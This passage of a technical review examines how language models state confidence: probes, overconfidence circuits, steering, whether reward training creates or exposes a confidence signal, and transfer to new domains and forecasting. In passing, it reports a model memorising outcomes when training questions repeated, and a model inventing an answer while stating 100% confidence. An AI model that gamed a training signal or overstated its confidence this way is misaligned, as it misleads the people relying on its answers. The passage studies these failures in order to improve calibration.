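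Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it when stating its confidence. To correct this, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral-7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that these models contain usable information. But they supplied the connection between the information and the stated confidence themselves, so the correction can't show that the model has a mechanism for using the information that is failing. Some of the probe's success may also come from recognising difficult questions, because it makes its prediction before the model begins to answer.

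When Miao and Ungar asked a model only to rate its confidence, its internal directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction for high confidence pointed partly toward low accuracy. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well.

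The experiment doesn't support that explanation well. The combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and Miao and Ungar measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. Written reasoning therefore could not have contaminated the measurement. The instruction to solve the problem may have changed how the model prepared its rating, but that is a different effect. In Magistral Small, which did reason before giving its rating, information about the rating built up as the reasoning went on.

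### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to find the parts of a model that make it confident when it is wrong. They studied two instruction-tuned models of about three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the correct answer. They then compared how strongly the model favoured high ratings over low ones in the two versions. In some cases inserting the truth made the model much less confident, and Zhao and colleagues used these to search for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They estimated the role of each connection as

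contribution ≈ (activity with wrong answer − activity with right answer) × sensitivity of the rating

where the sensitivity is an average over several steps between the two versions.

The effect was concentrated in a small part of the network. In the Qwen model, 3,000 of the 527,743 connections reproduced at least 70% of it, and removing them eliminated about three quarters of it. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and eight of the top ten components on one dataset were also in the top ten on the other two.

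Oddly, inserting the right answer lowers a model's confidence. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements. In one question, the model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The table gives the average change in the preference for high ratings over all the questions.

| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
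| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The model's confidence fell by about the same amount whatever replaced its answer. In these cases, it was apparently confident in "architect" because it favoured that answer, and the circuit responded to that preference whether or not the answer was true.

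This doesn't mean that the whole model is insensitive to correctness, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately selected cases in which the truth lowered confidence. In other cases the truth raised it, and the ten most important components were all different from the first ten. The models may therefore have one mechanism that favours their own answers and another that is more sensitive to the right ones. The published comparison doesn't establish how much each contributes to an ordinary rating.

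Steering the circuit towards lower confidence improved calibration considerably. For the Llama model on one dataset, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A slightly weaker setting gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The model's answers were the same at both settings, so the stronger steering almost certainly made its confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would have shown this directly.

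An ordinary correction that fits an S-shaped curve to the stated confidences did even better, with an ECE of 0.008. The intervention is therefore more useful as evidence about what causes overconfidence than as a fix, and Zhao and colleagues present it that way.

### Does a model act on its confidence?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether a confidence signal affects only the ratings a model gives or also its decision to answer at all. They gave 1,000 four-option trivia questions to GPT-4o and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

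GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier token probability was the best predictor of which ones, with a standardised effect about ten times as large as that of any of the alternatives, such as the question's general difficulty or type. At a confidence of 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

However, GPT-4o made only loose use of the information in its token probabilities when choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy was 64% when it had to answer everything and only 69% on the questions it chose to answer. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. If it had answered only the 43% of questions with the highest token probabilities, it should have been right about 94% of the time, assuming that the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The prompt may have contributed to this gap by warning that some questions might have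 no correct option, although every question had one.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B's activations toward low or high confidence while it decided whether to answer. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and on 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting, so these activations do control the decision. Between those two settings, the number of questions it answered nearly tripled, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59% to 54%. The extra answers were right about half the time, so abstaining on those questions had filtered out mistakes only weakly.

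A statistical analysis attributed 67% of steering's effect on abstention to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and another 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that steering works mainly by changing confidence. This argument is nearly circular, because Gemma abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, so the gap between that probability and the best answer's is almost the same thing as the decision. Kumaran and colleagues also derived the steering direction from questions where this gap was large or small, so the direction could equally represent the model's willingness to answer or its estimate of being right.

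### A chance of being right, or a readiness to commit?

Stated confidence looks more like willingness to answer than token probability does. In all four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested for abstention, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after accounting for token probability. But it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its extra influence on the decision would be hard to explain if it were simply a second estimate of correctness.

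The same split appears when a model answers, rates its confidence, and then decides whether to give a user the answer or abstain. In four models that don't reason at length, stated confidence predicted this decision substantially better than it predicted correctness, while token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. After removing the overlap with token probability, stated confidence still correlated with the decision but was close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Four reasoning models showed a similar split. In Gemma, the activations after the answer already predicted whether the model would abstain, before it was offered that option, and the directions for this decision and for correctness were roughly at right angles.

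On this view, the signal Gemma stores at the line break mostly reflects its tendency to stick with its answer. That would explain why the signal accounts for much more of the stated confidence than token probabilities do, yet doesn't make the ratings better at detecting errors. This view also fits Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which confidence in wrong answers depended on whether the answer was the model's own.

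Such a signal could still be moderately related to accuracy, because a model tends to settle more firmly on answers it knows. Both interpretations are therefore compatible with Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 and with the weak connection that Miao and Ungar found. However, Miao and Ungar asked for the rating before the model had attempted the problem, so it couldn't depend on how well a particular answer fit the question. Their models were also smaller, and the one with the most detailed results had no instruction tuning, so the close agreement between their right angles and those in Gemma may be partly a coincidence.

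Researchers still disagree about what is wrong with an overconfident rating. Miao and Ungar argue that the model has a good estimate of its accuracy but fails to report it. If the rating instead expresses a readiness to commit to an answer, the model may be accurately reporting something other than its chance of being right. Miao and Ungar steered only along the confidence direction. Steering only along the accuracy direction would help decide between these explanations, because a change in stated confidence would show that the rating depends at least a little on the accuracy signal.

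## Does reward training create an internal signal or expose one already there?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that reward training teaches a model to report an internal signal it already had. The best support comes from probes, which can often separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones before any calibration training, about as well as the model's stated confidence does afterwards. Comparisons of a model's internals before and after training also support this view, but they are weaker evidence than they first seem.

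The exposure hypothesis is that the model already has a signal, before reward training, that varies with whether it knows the answer, and that it learns from the reward to turn that signal into a suitable confidence score. The creation hypothesis is that the model starts without this signal and develops one because the reward makes it useful.

| | Exposure | Creation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model before training | Separates right from wrong answers about as well as the trained model's stated confidence | Does clearly worse than the trained model's stated confidence |
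| Activations after training | Change mainly where the model turns the signal into a number | Contain information about correctness that was missing before |
| New domains | Stated confidence is informative wherever the old signal was | Stated confidence is informative only where the patterns learned in training still hold |

Creating a signal is hard to distinguish from exposing one, because researchers train a probe on answers marked right or wrong. The probe might combine features such as the question's topic and length into an estimate that the model never computes. Reward training could teach the model to combine the same features, in which case the information would have been there before training but the estimate would be new.

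### Inside a model trained to state its confidence

Guo and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of a model before and after reward training. They argue that the model has a weak internal structure related to confidence before reward training, which the training sharpens. With the Brier reward, training lowered their Llama model's average stated confidence from 87% to 40%, while its accuracy stayed near 35%. The correlation between the model's stated confidence on a question and the share of its sampled answers that were right also rose, from 0.18 to 0.52.

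To find where the model's output had changed, they compared the two versions' predictions at every token of a response, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P(token) × ln[P(token) / Q(token)]

P and Q are the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token, and the sum is zero if the versions agree completely. The probabilities changed most for the digit that states the confidence and barely changed for the word "Confidence" before it.

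Guo and colleagues conclude that training left the reasoning largely as it was, but their appendix shows that most of the total change was in the reasoning, because the reasoning has many more tokens than the digit. If the digit changes by 1 and each of 200 reasoning tokens changes by 0.01, the reasoning accounts for two thirds of the total. A new signal could develop through many small changes, so the result doesn't rule out that training created one.

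They then measured how much the activations had changed, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its common linear form, CKA works as follows:

1. Run both versions of the model on the same texts. At one layer, record the activations at the confidence digit and subtract their average.
2. For each version, multiply the activations for every pair of texts together (a dot product). The resulting table, K for one version and L for the other, shows which texts the model represents as similar.
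3. Compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the two tables are the same apart from their overall scale. In the model trained to state its confidence, CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. Guo and colleagues infer that the model didn't need to build a substantially new representation.

But CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss a small change that matters a lot. Suppose the untrained model's activations vary along a single direction that has nothing to do with correctness. Training then adds an unrelated direction with a tenth as much variance, which separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. CKA would be

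1 / √(1 + 0.1²) = 0.995

A probe would improve from chance to perfect discrimination, while CKA would barely change. Real activations vary in many directions, so the change in CKA could be larger or smaller, but a CKA near 1 can't show that the signal existed before reward training.

Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens to track how the model's stated confidence develops across layers. This method applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to show what the model would write if it stopped there. Before training, most of the probability ended up on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the probability shifted to low digits in the late layers for many wrong answers, and confidence in right answers fell somewhat.

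The late change in the logit lens results fits the paper's interpretation that training changed a late step that converts an existing signal into a number. But the logit lens would probably show a late change whether training created the signal or exposed an existing one, because activations in earlier layers usually aren't yet in a form that the output layer can read.

In a further test, Guo and colleagues replaced the activations at single tokens. Replacing them at the confidence digit changed almost nothing, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning changed more. The model therefore seems to draw its confidence from the reasoning as a whole, much as Magistral Small did in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues. The test doesn't show whether it already did so before training. Guo and colleagues call these results suggestive because they replaced only one token's activations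 at a time.

### A marker that changes the late layers

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning whenever it reached a doubtful step. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. A model with a chance p of being right therefore averages 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so writing the marker gives a higher average score when p is below about 57%.

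In this model, CKA fell further and further below 1 in the late layers. The size and location of the parameter changes were similar to those in the model trained to state a confidence, so the size of the update can't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues conclude that the marker required a new internal state, whereas stated confidence could build on an existing one. The comparison also shows that CKA responds to some changes from training, which makes the flat result for stated confidence more informative.

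However, the two models differed in more than their rewards. The marker model first went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, with a learning rate ten times that of the later reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe no such stage for the other model, so the changes in the late layers may come from imitation rather than reward. Language models also rarely write a marker in the middle of a sentence, so the late layers, which prepare the next token, might have to change a lot to produce one even if the model already had an internal signal of doubt.

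After training, a probe on the activations around the marker predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74 at its best layer. A fair comparison with the untrained model was hardly possible, because that model used the marker on only 133 of the 1,100 test questions and got all but three of those wrong.

### Can reward only redistribute existing responses?

Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for exposure. They model a small training update as

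new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η × reward)

where η is the size of the step. The table shows one update with η = 1 for a model that has three possible responses to a question.

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confidence | 0.99 | 30% | 69% |
| Wrong, 90% confidence | −0.81 | 60% | 23% |
| Wrong, 20% confidence | −0.04 | 10% | 8% |

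A reward-training update makes the right answer more probable, and the overconfident wrong answer loses much more probability than the cautious wrong answer. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the update can make an existing correct line of reasoning more likely but can't create one. They point out that this describes a single small step and not a whole training run.

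The limit becomes much looser over many updates. If the rewards stay the same, each update multiplies the ratio between two responses' probabilities by the same factor. A response that starts a million times less likely than another, but earns 1 point more, becomes equally likely once the step sizes add up to 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million). A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't rule out any response.

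In practice, training can only reinforce responses the model writes. In a run with 640,000 answers, like the main one by Damani and colleagues, a response with a starting probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear if that probability stayed the same. It could appear later if earlier updates made similar responses more common.

Some models stay close to their initial behavior. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tracked models trained on mathematics with three calibration rewards. The models continued to produce only a few different confidence values per question. Their Brier score and ECE improved, but their AUROC fell. When a supervised stage came first, the models produced about twice as many values, and AUROC was markedly better. In the runs without that stage, reward seems to have corrected the general level of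 confidence but not to have created or exposed much of a signal.

The argument has a more basic gap, because it concerns the model's responses, while the two hypotheses concern what produces them. Suppose an untrained model writes "90%" four times out of five and "30%" otherwise, at random, whatever the question. Its confidence carries no information. Redistribution could leave it writing "90%" on questions it usually gets right and "30%" on questions it usually gets wrong. Its confidence would then separate right answers from wrong ones, even though every one of these responses was possible before training. To do the same on new questions, the model needs an internal signal that differs between questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. The argument doesn't establish whether that signal existed before training.

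### How little reinforcement learning changes the weights

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after this stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

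Longer training doesn't seem to change this much. In one run, the unchanged share fell slowly and levelled off at around 80%. It was 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 steps.

Different runs also tend to change the same parameters. Two runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains a structure that different kinds of training partly share. That would fit the idea that reward training exposes an existing signal, although none of these models was trained for calibration.

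But 5% of the parameters in an eight-billion-parameter model is still 400 million. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread over nearly all layers and were almost full-rank, meaning they weren't confined to a few directions. Since Morris and colleagues improved a model's mathematics scores by adjusting just 13 numbers, the number of changed parameters is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

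Some parameters may also appear unchanged because their updates were too small to register. The models store parameters in bfloat16, a compact format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding can erase very small updates.

The small parameter changes come mainly from training on text that the model was already likely to write, rather than from the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own accepted answers left 91% of the parameters unchanged, while preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

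This evidence is consistent with reinforcement learning mostly sharpening existing abilities, but it can't rule out new ones. For confidence, probes are a more direct test because they measure what information is available before reward training.

### Probes before and after training

The clearest comparison comes from the trivia experiment by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, in which the reward-trained model's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.86, only slightly above the 0.82 for a probe on the untrained model. Most of the improvement therefore needs no new information. The remaining 0.04 could reflect new information, but a probe only sets a lower limit on what a model's activations contain, so the model may just have learned to use them better.

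Sarfati and colleagues probed Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already trained to reason, before and after calibration training. The calibration training used DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately. Sarfati's team trained the probes on activations from just before the final answer, using about 4,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 580 answers to harder competition problems.

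| Model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of the best other signal |
|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.894 | 0.752 |
| After calibration training | 0.929 | 0.865 |

Token probability was the best signal other than the probe in both cases, so the trained model's stated confidence scored no higher than 0.865. The probe scored at least that high on the untrained model. It improved slightly after training, so training may have added some information, but the difference is small for a test with only 145 separate problems.

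The comparison isn't exact, because the two versions wrote different answers under different prompts, and AUROC depends on which answers are wrong. Sarfati and colleagues also warn that the probe's training questions overlap with the model's. They caution against reading the similar probe results as evidence that training left the activations unchanged.

Their forecasting experiments show a similar pattern across models. In two GLM models that they hadn't trained for forecasting, probes had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78, while stated confidence reached only 0.67 and 0.69. In the model trained for forecasting with reinforcement learning, both scored about 0.76. Training seems to have raised the AUROC of stated confidence to a level that probes could already reach without it, though these are different models with different prompts.

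In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, a linear probe did much worse than the reward-trained model's stated confidence. This seems to contradict the idea that reward training exposes an existing signal, because one might expect the probe to find a signal that was already there.

But they never probed the pretrained model that reward training started from. They probed a version trained only for correctness, and only at its last layer. Probes for correctness often work better in earlier layers, and Sarfati and colleagues found that they worked best between layers 19 and 24 of 36. The correctness-only model's token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the probe did, so the probe missed information that the model had.

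Damani and colleagues suggest something close to exposing an existing signal. They think calibration may improve when the same model produces both the answer and the confidence, because the confidence can then draw on the representations that produced the answer. But their reward-trained model also analyzes its answer in writing before it states a confidence, and some of the signal may arise only during that analysis. A probe on the untrained model's answer couldn't find that part of the signal.

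Exposing an existing signal can be enough to improve calibration. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe on factual questions, replaced the confidence in the model's own responses with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses. On questions unlike those in training, the ECE of Qwen3-14B fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The model learned, without any calibration reward, to state roughly the confidence that the probe had read from its activations. Reward therefore wouldn't have to create a signal to produce improvements of this size, though this doesn't prove that reward works in the same way.

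The probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. It was much less useful for choosing the right answer among several attempts at the same question, where it did little better than taking the most common answer.

Reward training can have the same limit. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model that acts step by step in simulated environments. At each step, the agent states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed, and a Brier reward compares this with the eventual outcome. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Hathidara measured two kinds of discrimination over the first three steps:

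| AUROC over the first three steps | Untrained | After four versions of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks the agent tends to solve and tasks it tends to fail | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Between successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

The untrained agent was already good at telling easy tasks from hard ones. Training improved this slightly, but didn't detectably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one. The largest effect of training was to teach the agent to report at the first step something it could previously report only after some feedback from the environment. In one test, the untrained agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks. After training, its confidence at that step had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70.

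In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, training did help the agent tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step, with a wide margin of error (0.11 to 0.43). Every attempt at a task begins with the same text, so the agent could only have been judging its own first move. This is the best candidate for a signal that reward created. But the agent also went from solving 15% of the games to solving 26%, and learning which moves are good may have made its own moves easier to judge. Hathidara didn't probe the untrained agent's activations, which may already have contained a signal separating good first moves from bad ones.

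## Does calibration learned in one domain carry over to others?

Calibration carries over only in part. A language model trained on one kind of question usually gets somewhat better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones on other kinds too. But the probabilities it gives are often far off, because the right level of confidence depends on how hard the new questions are. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on trivia ranked its arithmetic answers well by how likely they were to be right, but gave them the wrong probabilities.

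### From HotpotQA and mathematics to other questions

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other question sets and their mathematics-trained models on five. The table gives averages over those sets. The classifier is again a separate model that judges the correctness-only model's answers.

| Tests | Source of the confidence | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
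|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six outside HotpotQA | Pretrained model, stated | 53.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Six outside HotpotQA | Correctness-only reward, stated | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six outside HotpotQA | Correctness-only, classifier | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Six outside HotpotQA | Calibration reward, stated | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Five outside mathematics | Pretrained model, stated | 47.8 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
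| Five outside mathematics | Correctness-only reward, stated | 52.5 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Five outside mathematics | Correctness-only, classifier | 52.5 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Five outside mathematics | Calibration reward, stated | 50.9 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The calibration reward cut expected calibration error (ECE) on unfamiliar questions by nearly half, while the correctness-only reward increased it. But a model that starts out overconfident can lower its ECE just by stating lower confidence, without learning anything about its own answers. Only a rise in AUROC shows that the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones has transferred.

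The last column below shows how far such a habit could go. It gives the ECE that a model would get if it wrote 62%, its accuracy on HotpotQA, after every answer.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, pretrained | AUROC, calibration reward | ECE, pretrained | ECE, calibration reward | ECE, always 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
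| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Average | 56.2 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The imaginary model, with its fixed confidence, has an average ECE of 0.24, so lowering a fixed number could produce most of the fall from 0.40 to 0.21. The same goes for the model trained on mathematics. Its average ECE was 0.25, and it would have been 0.26 if the model had always written 69%, its accuracy on new problems from its training collection.

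Always stating the same confidence gives an AUROC of 0.50, so it can't explain the gain in AUROC. AUROC rose on all six tests, although the rise on GPQA is within the margin of error. Some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore transferred, and it improved the average Brier score, which was 0.21 for the real model and would be 0.25 for the imaginary one.

On CommonsenseQA, training left the model's overall level of confidence badly off, raising its ECE from 0.00 to 0.30. Only 9% of the trained model's answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, and most of the rest must be underconfidence. If the model was consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA and overconfident on SimpleQA, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%, and about 46% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%. Confidence would then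 have fallen with accuracy, but by much too little.

The correctness-only model was better calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09. Damani and colleagues attribute this to luck, because its confidence is 85% to 100% on everything and CommonsenseQA is easy. By the same reasoning, their own model's calibration on TriviaQA was probably luck too, because its accuracy there was almost the same as on HotpotQA.

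The AUROC on TriviaQA is harder to dismiss. In training, the model could learn to lower its confidence when a relevant paragraph was missing, but the TriviaQA questions came with no paragraphs, so it must have picked up on something else. One response to a SimpleQA question suggests what that could be. Asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the model invented a name, remarked in its analysis that the name wasn't well known in the field, and stated 25% confidence. The correctness-only model invented a different name and stated 100%.

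Damani and colleagues also trained two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, on HotpotQA. Both gained little discrimination on that test, with an AUROC of 0.58, but on the six other tests they averaged 0.65 and 0.71 respectively, up from 0.56 and 0.59 before training. The higher scores on the other tests probably reflect the mix of questions rather than a better sense of confidence outside the training domain. The HotpotQA test questions all came with the evidence needed to answer them, so they may have differed less in difficulty.

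### Three explanations, one of them tested

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why calibration transferred better with their reward than with a classifier:

- The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty, and this kind of reasoning may work on any subject.
- The model's accuracy keeps changing during training, so its confidence has to keep adapting, which might make it more robust.
- One model produces both answer and confidence, so the confidence can draw on the activations behind the answer.

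They tested only the written analysis directly. When they told the trained model to skip it, ECE on the six other tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. The reward therefore matters more than the analysis for ECE. But without the analysis, the trained model's Brier score was also 0.26, no better than always stating 62% confidence. Most of the transferred discrimination may depend on the analysis, and an AUROC for this comparison would have helped settle that.

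The evidence for the shared-activations explanation is only indirect. On HotpotQA the classifier was nearly as good as the reward-trained model at spotting wrong answers (0.66 against 0.69), but it fell much further behind on other questions (0.58 against 0.68). A separate model would show this pattern if it lacked something the answering model has. But the classifier also wrote no analysis and learned from the answers of a model whose accuracy had stopped changing, and either difference could produce the same pattern. A linear probe that used the answering model's own activations reached only 0.53 on the other tests, and it had hardly worked on HotpotQA either.

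The idea about changing accuracy is the least tested. Damani and colleagues trained one model's confidence without changing its answers, and its AUROC on other datasets was only 0.57. However, that model had barely learned to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones on HotpotQA, so it had little to transfer.

*SanSi* (2026) compares reward with supervision more cleanly, using a model that chooses among given options. The reward is designed so that its average gradient follows the Brier score. On tasks close to the training tasks, the model had an ECE of 0.129 with the reward and 0.149 with a supervised loss. If reward training does produce more robust confidence, the advantage here was small.

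### Better calibration at the cost of wrong answers

The mathematics model was better calibrated on every test outside mathematics when it was first trained on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 than when it was trained by reward alone.

| Test | Accuracy (%), reward alone | Accuracy (%), with warm-up | AUROC, reward alone | AUROC, with warm-up | ECE, reward alone | ECE, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
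| SimpleQA | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| TriviaQA | 61.0 | 55.6 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.1 | 77.6 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPQA | 43.3 | 32.6 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| HotpotQA | 48.3 | 41.6 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

It also lost seven percentage points of accuracy on average, making it less accurate than the untrained model. When Damani and colleagues read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were a mathematics problem. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised its average accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%.

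The same line reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62 and raised ECE from 0.18 to 0.21. Giving a number where a name should be is an easy mistake to notice, so these mistakes may have made the model look better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it was. Reward alone gave an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.25, so the remaining advantage is small.

### Forecasting, where the outcome is the only feedback

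Forecasting requires a different kind of transfer, from past events to future ones. Nobody can check the model's answer or give feedback on it until the outcome is known.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw each question once, in chronological order, because repeating questions after their outcomes were known led it to memorise the results. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that another language model had written from news articles.

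They then tested the models on 1,265 later questions, such as whether Apple would launch a certain phone on a certain day. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question closed. A missing or unreadable forecast counted as 50%, which scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
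| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with a learned expectation. Trained this way, the small model forecast significantly better than o1, a leading reasoning model of the time, and its calibration error came close to the market's. It was still much less accurate than the market, with a Brier score 0.039 worse. A calibration error of six percentage points at every level of confidence would add only about 0.004 to that score, so the model mainly lacked information. This isn't surprising, since it saw only headlines and traders could read anything. In a simulation that bet one share on every question against the market price, the small model's forecasts earned $52 and o1's earned $39, so the small model's forecasts may have contained information that the price didn't reflect.

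The training algorithm mattered as much here as in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. With standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing transfer between sets of questions. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for its own evidence and to forecast the same event on several dates. Some events had more than two possible outcomes, so their Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes and can exceed 1. The score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on new questions from the collection used in training, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a separate benchmark, an improvement of about 14% in each case.

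Part of this improvement comes from better research. When Ye and colleagues gave one model the evidence that another had collected, they found that training had improved both the search and the probabilities drawn from the evidence. Accuracy rose by about seven to nine percentage points, which would lower the Brier score even without better calibration. The two benchmarks also cover the same three months of 2026. Skill at forecasting news events carried over to a new set of news events, but we can't tell from the scores how much of that was calibration.

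In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to estimate, at each point in an American football game, the chance that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding the model according to the result of each game made its calibration worse. They attribute this to the noise in single results and to the training having also made the model's written reasoning incoherent.

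The researchers replaced each game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations. If a team has a 70% chance of winning, a single result, scored 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.21. The average of 100 independent results has a variance of 0.0021, and the best prediction is still 70%. They also kept the reward from changing the model's reasoning, either by having the model predict without reasoning or by excluding the reasoning from the training update. When it predicted without reasoning, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model that had not been trained on the task.

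Turtel and colleagues got good forecasts by training on single outcomes, so noise alone can't prevent a model from learning to forecast well. Football may differ because every play in a game shares the same final result, so thousands of plays provide far fewer independent outcomes than thousands of separate questions.

The success in football is also narrow. The trained model, the frontier model and a simple table of past win rates all reached the same Brier score. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's slightly better score to live information about the game. The trained model had, in effect, learned to reproduce the table, which is enough for calibration on football, but there is no reason to expect it to help with anything else.

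### How people learn calibration

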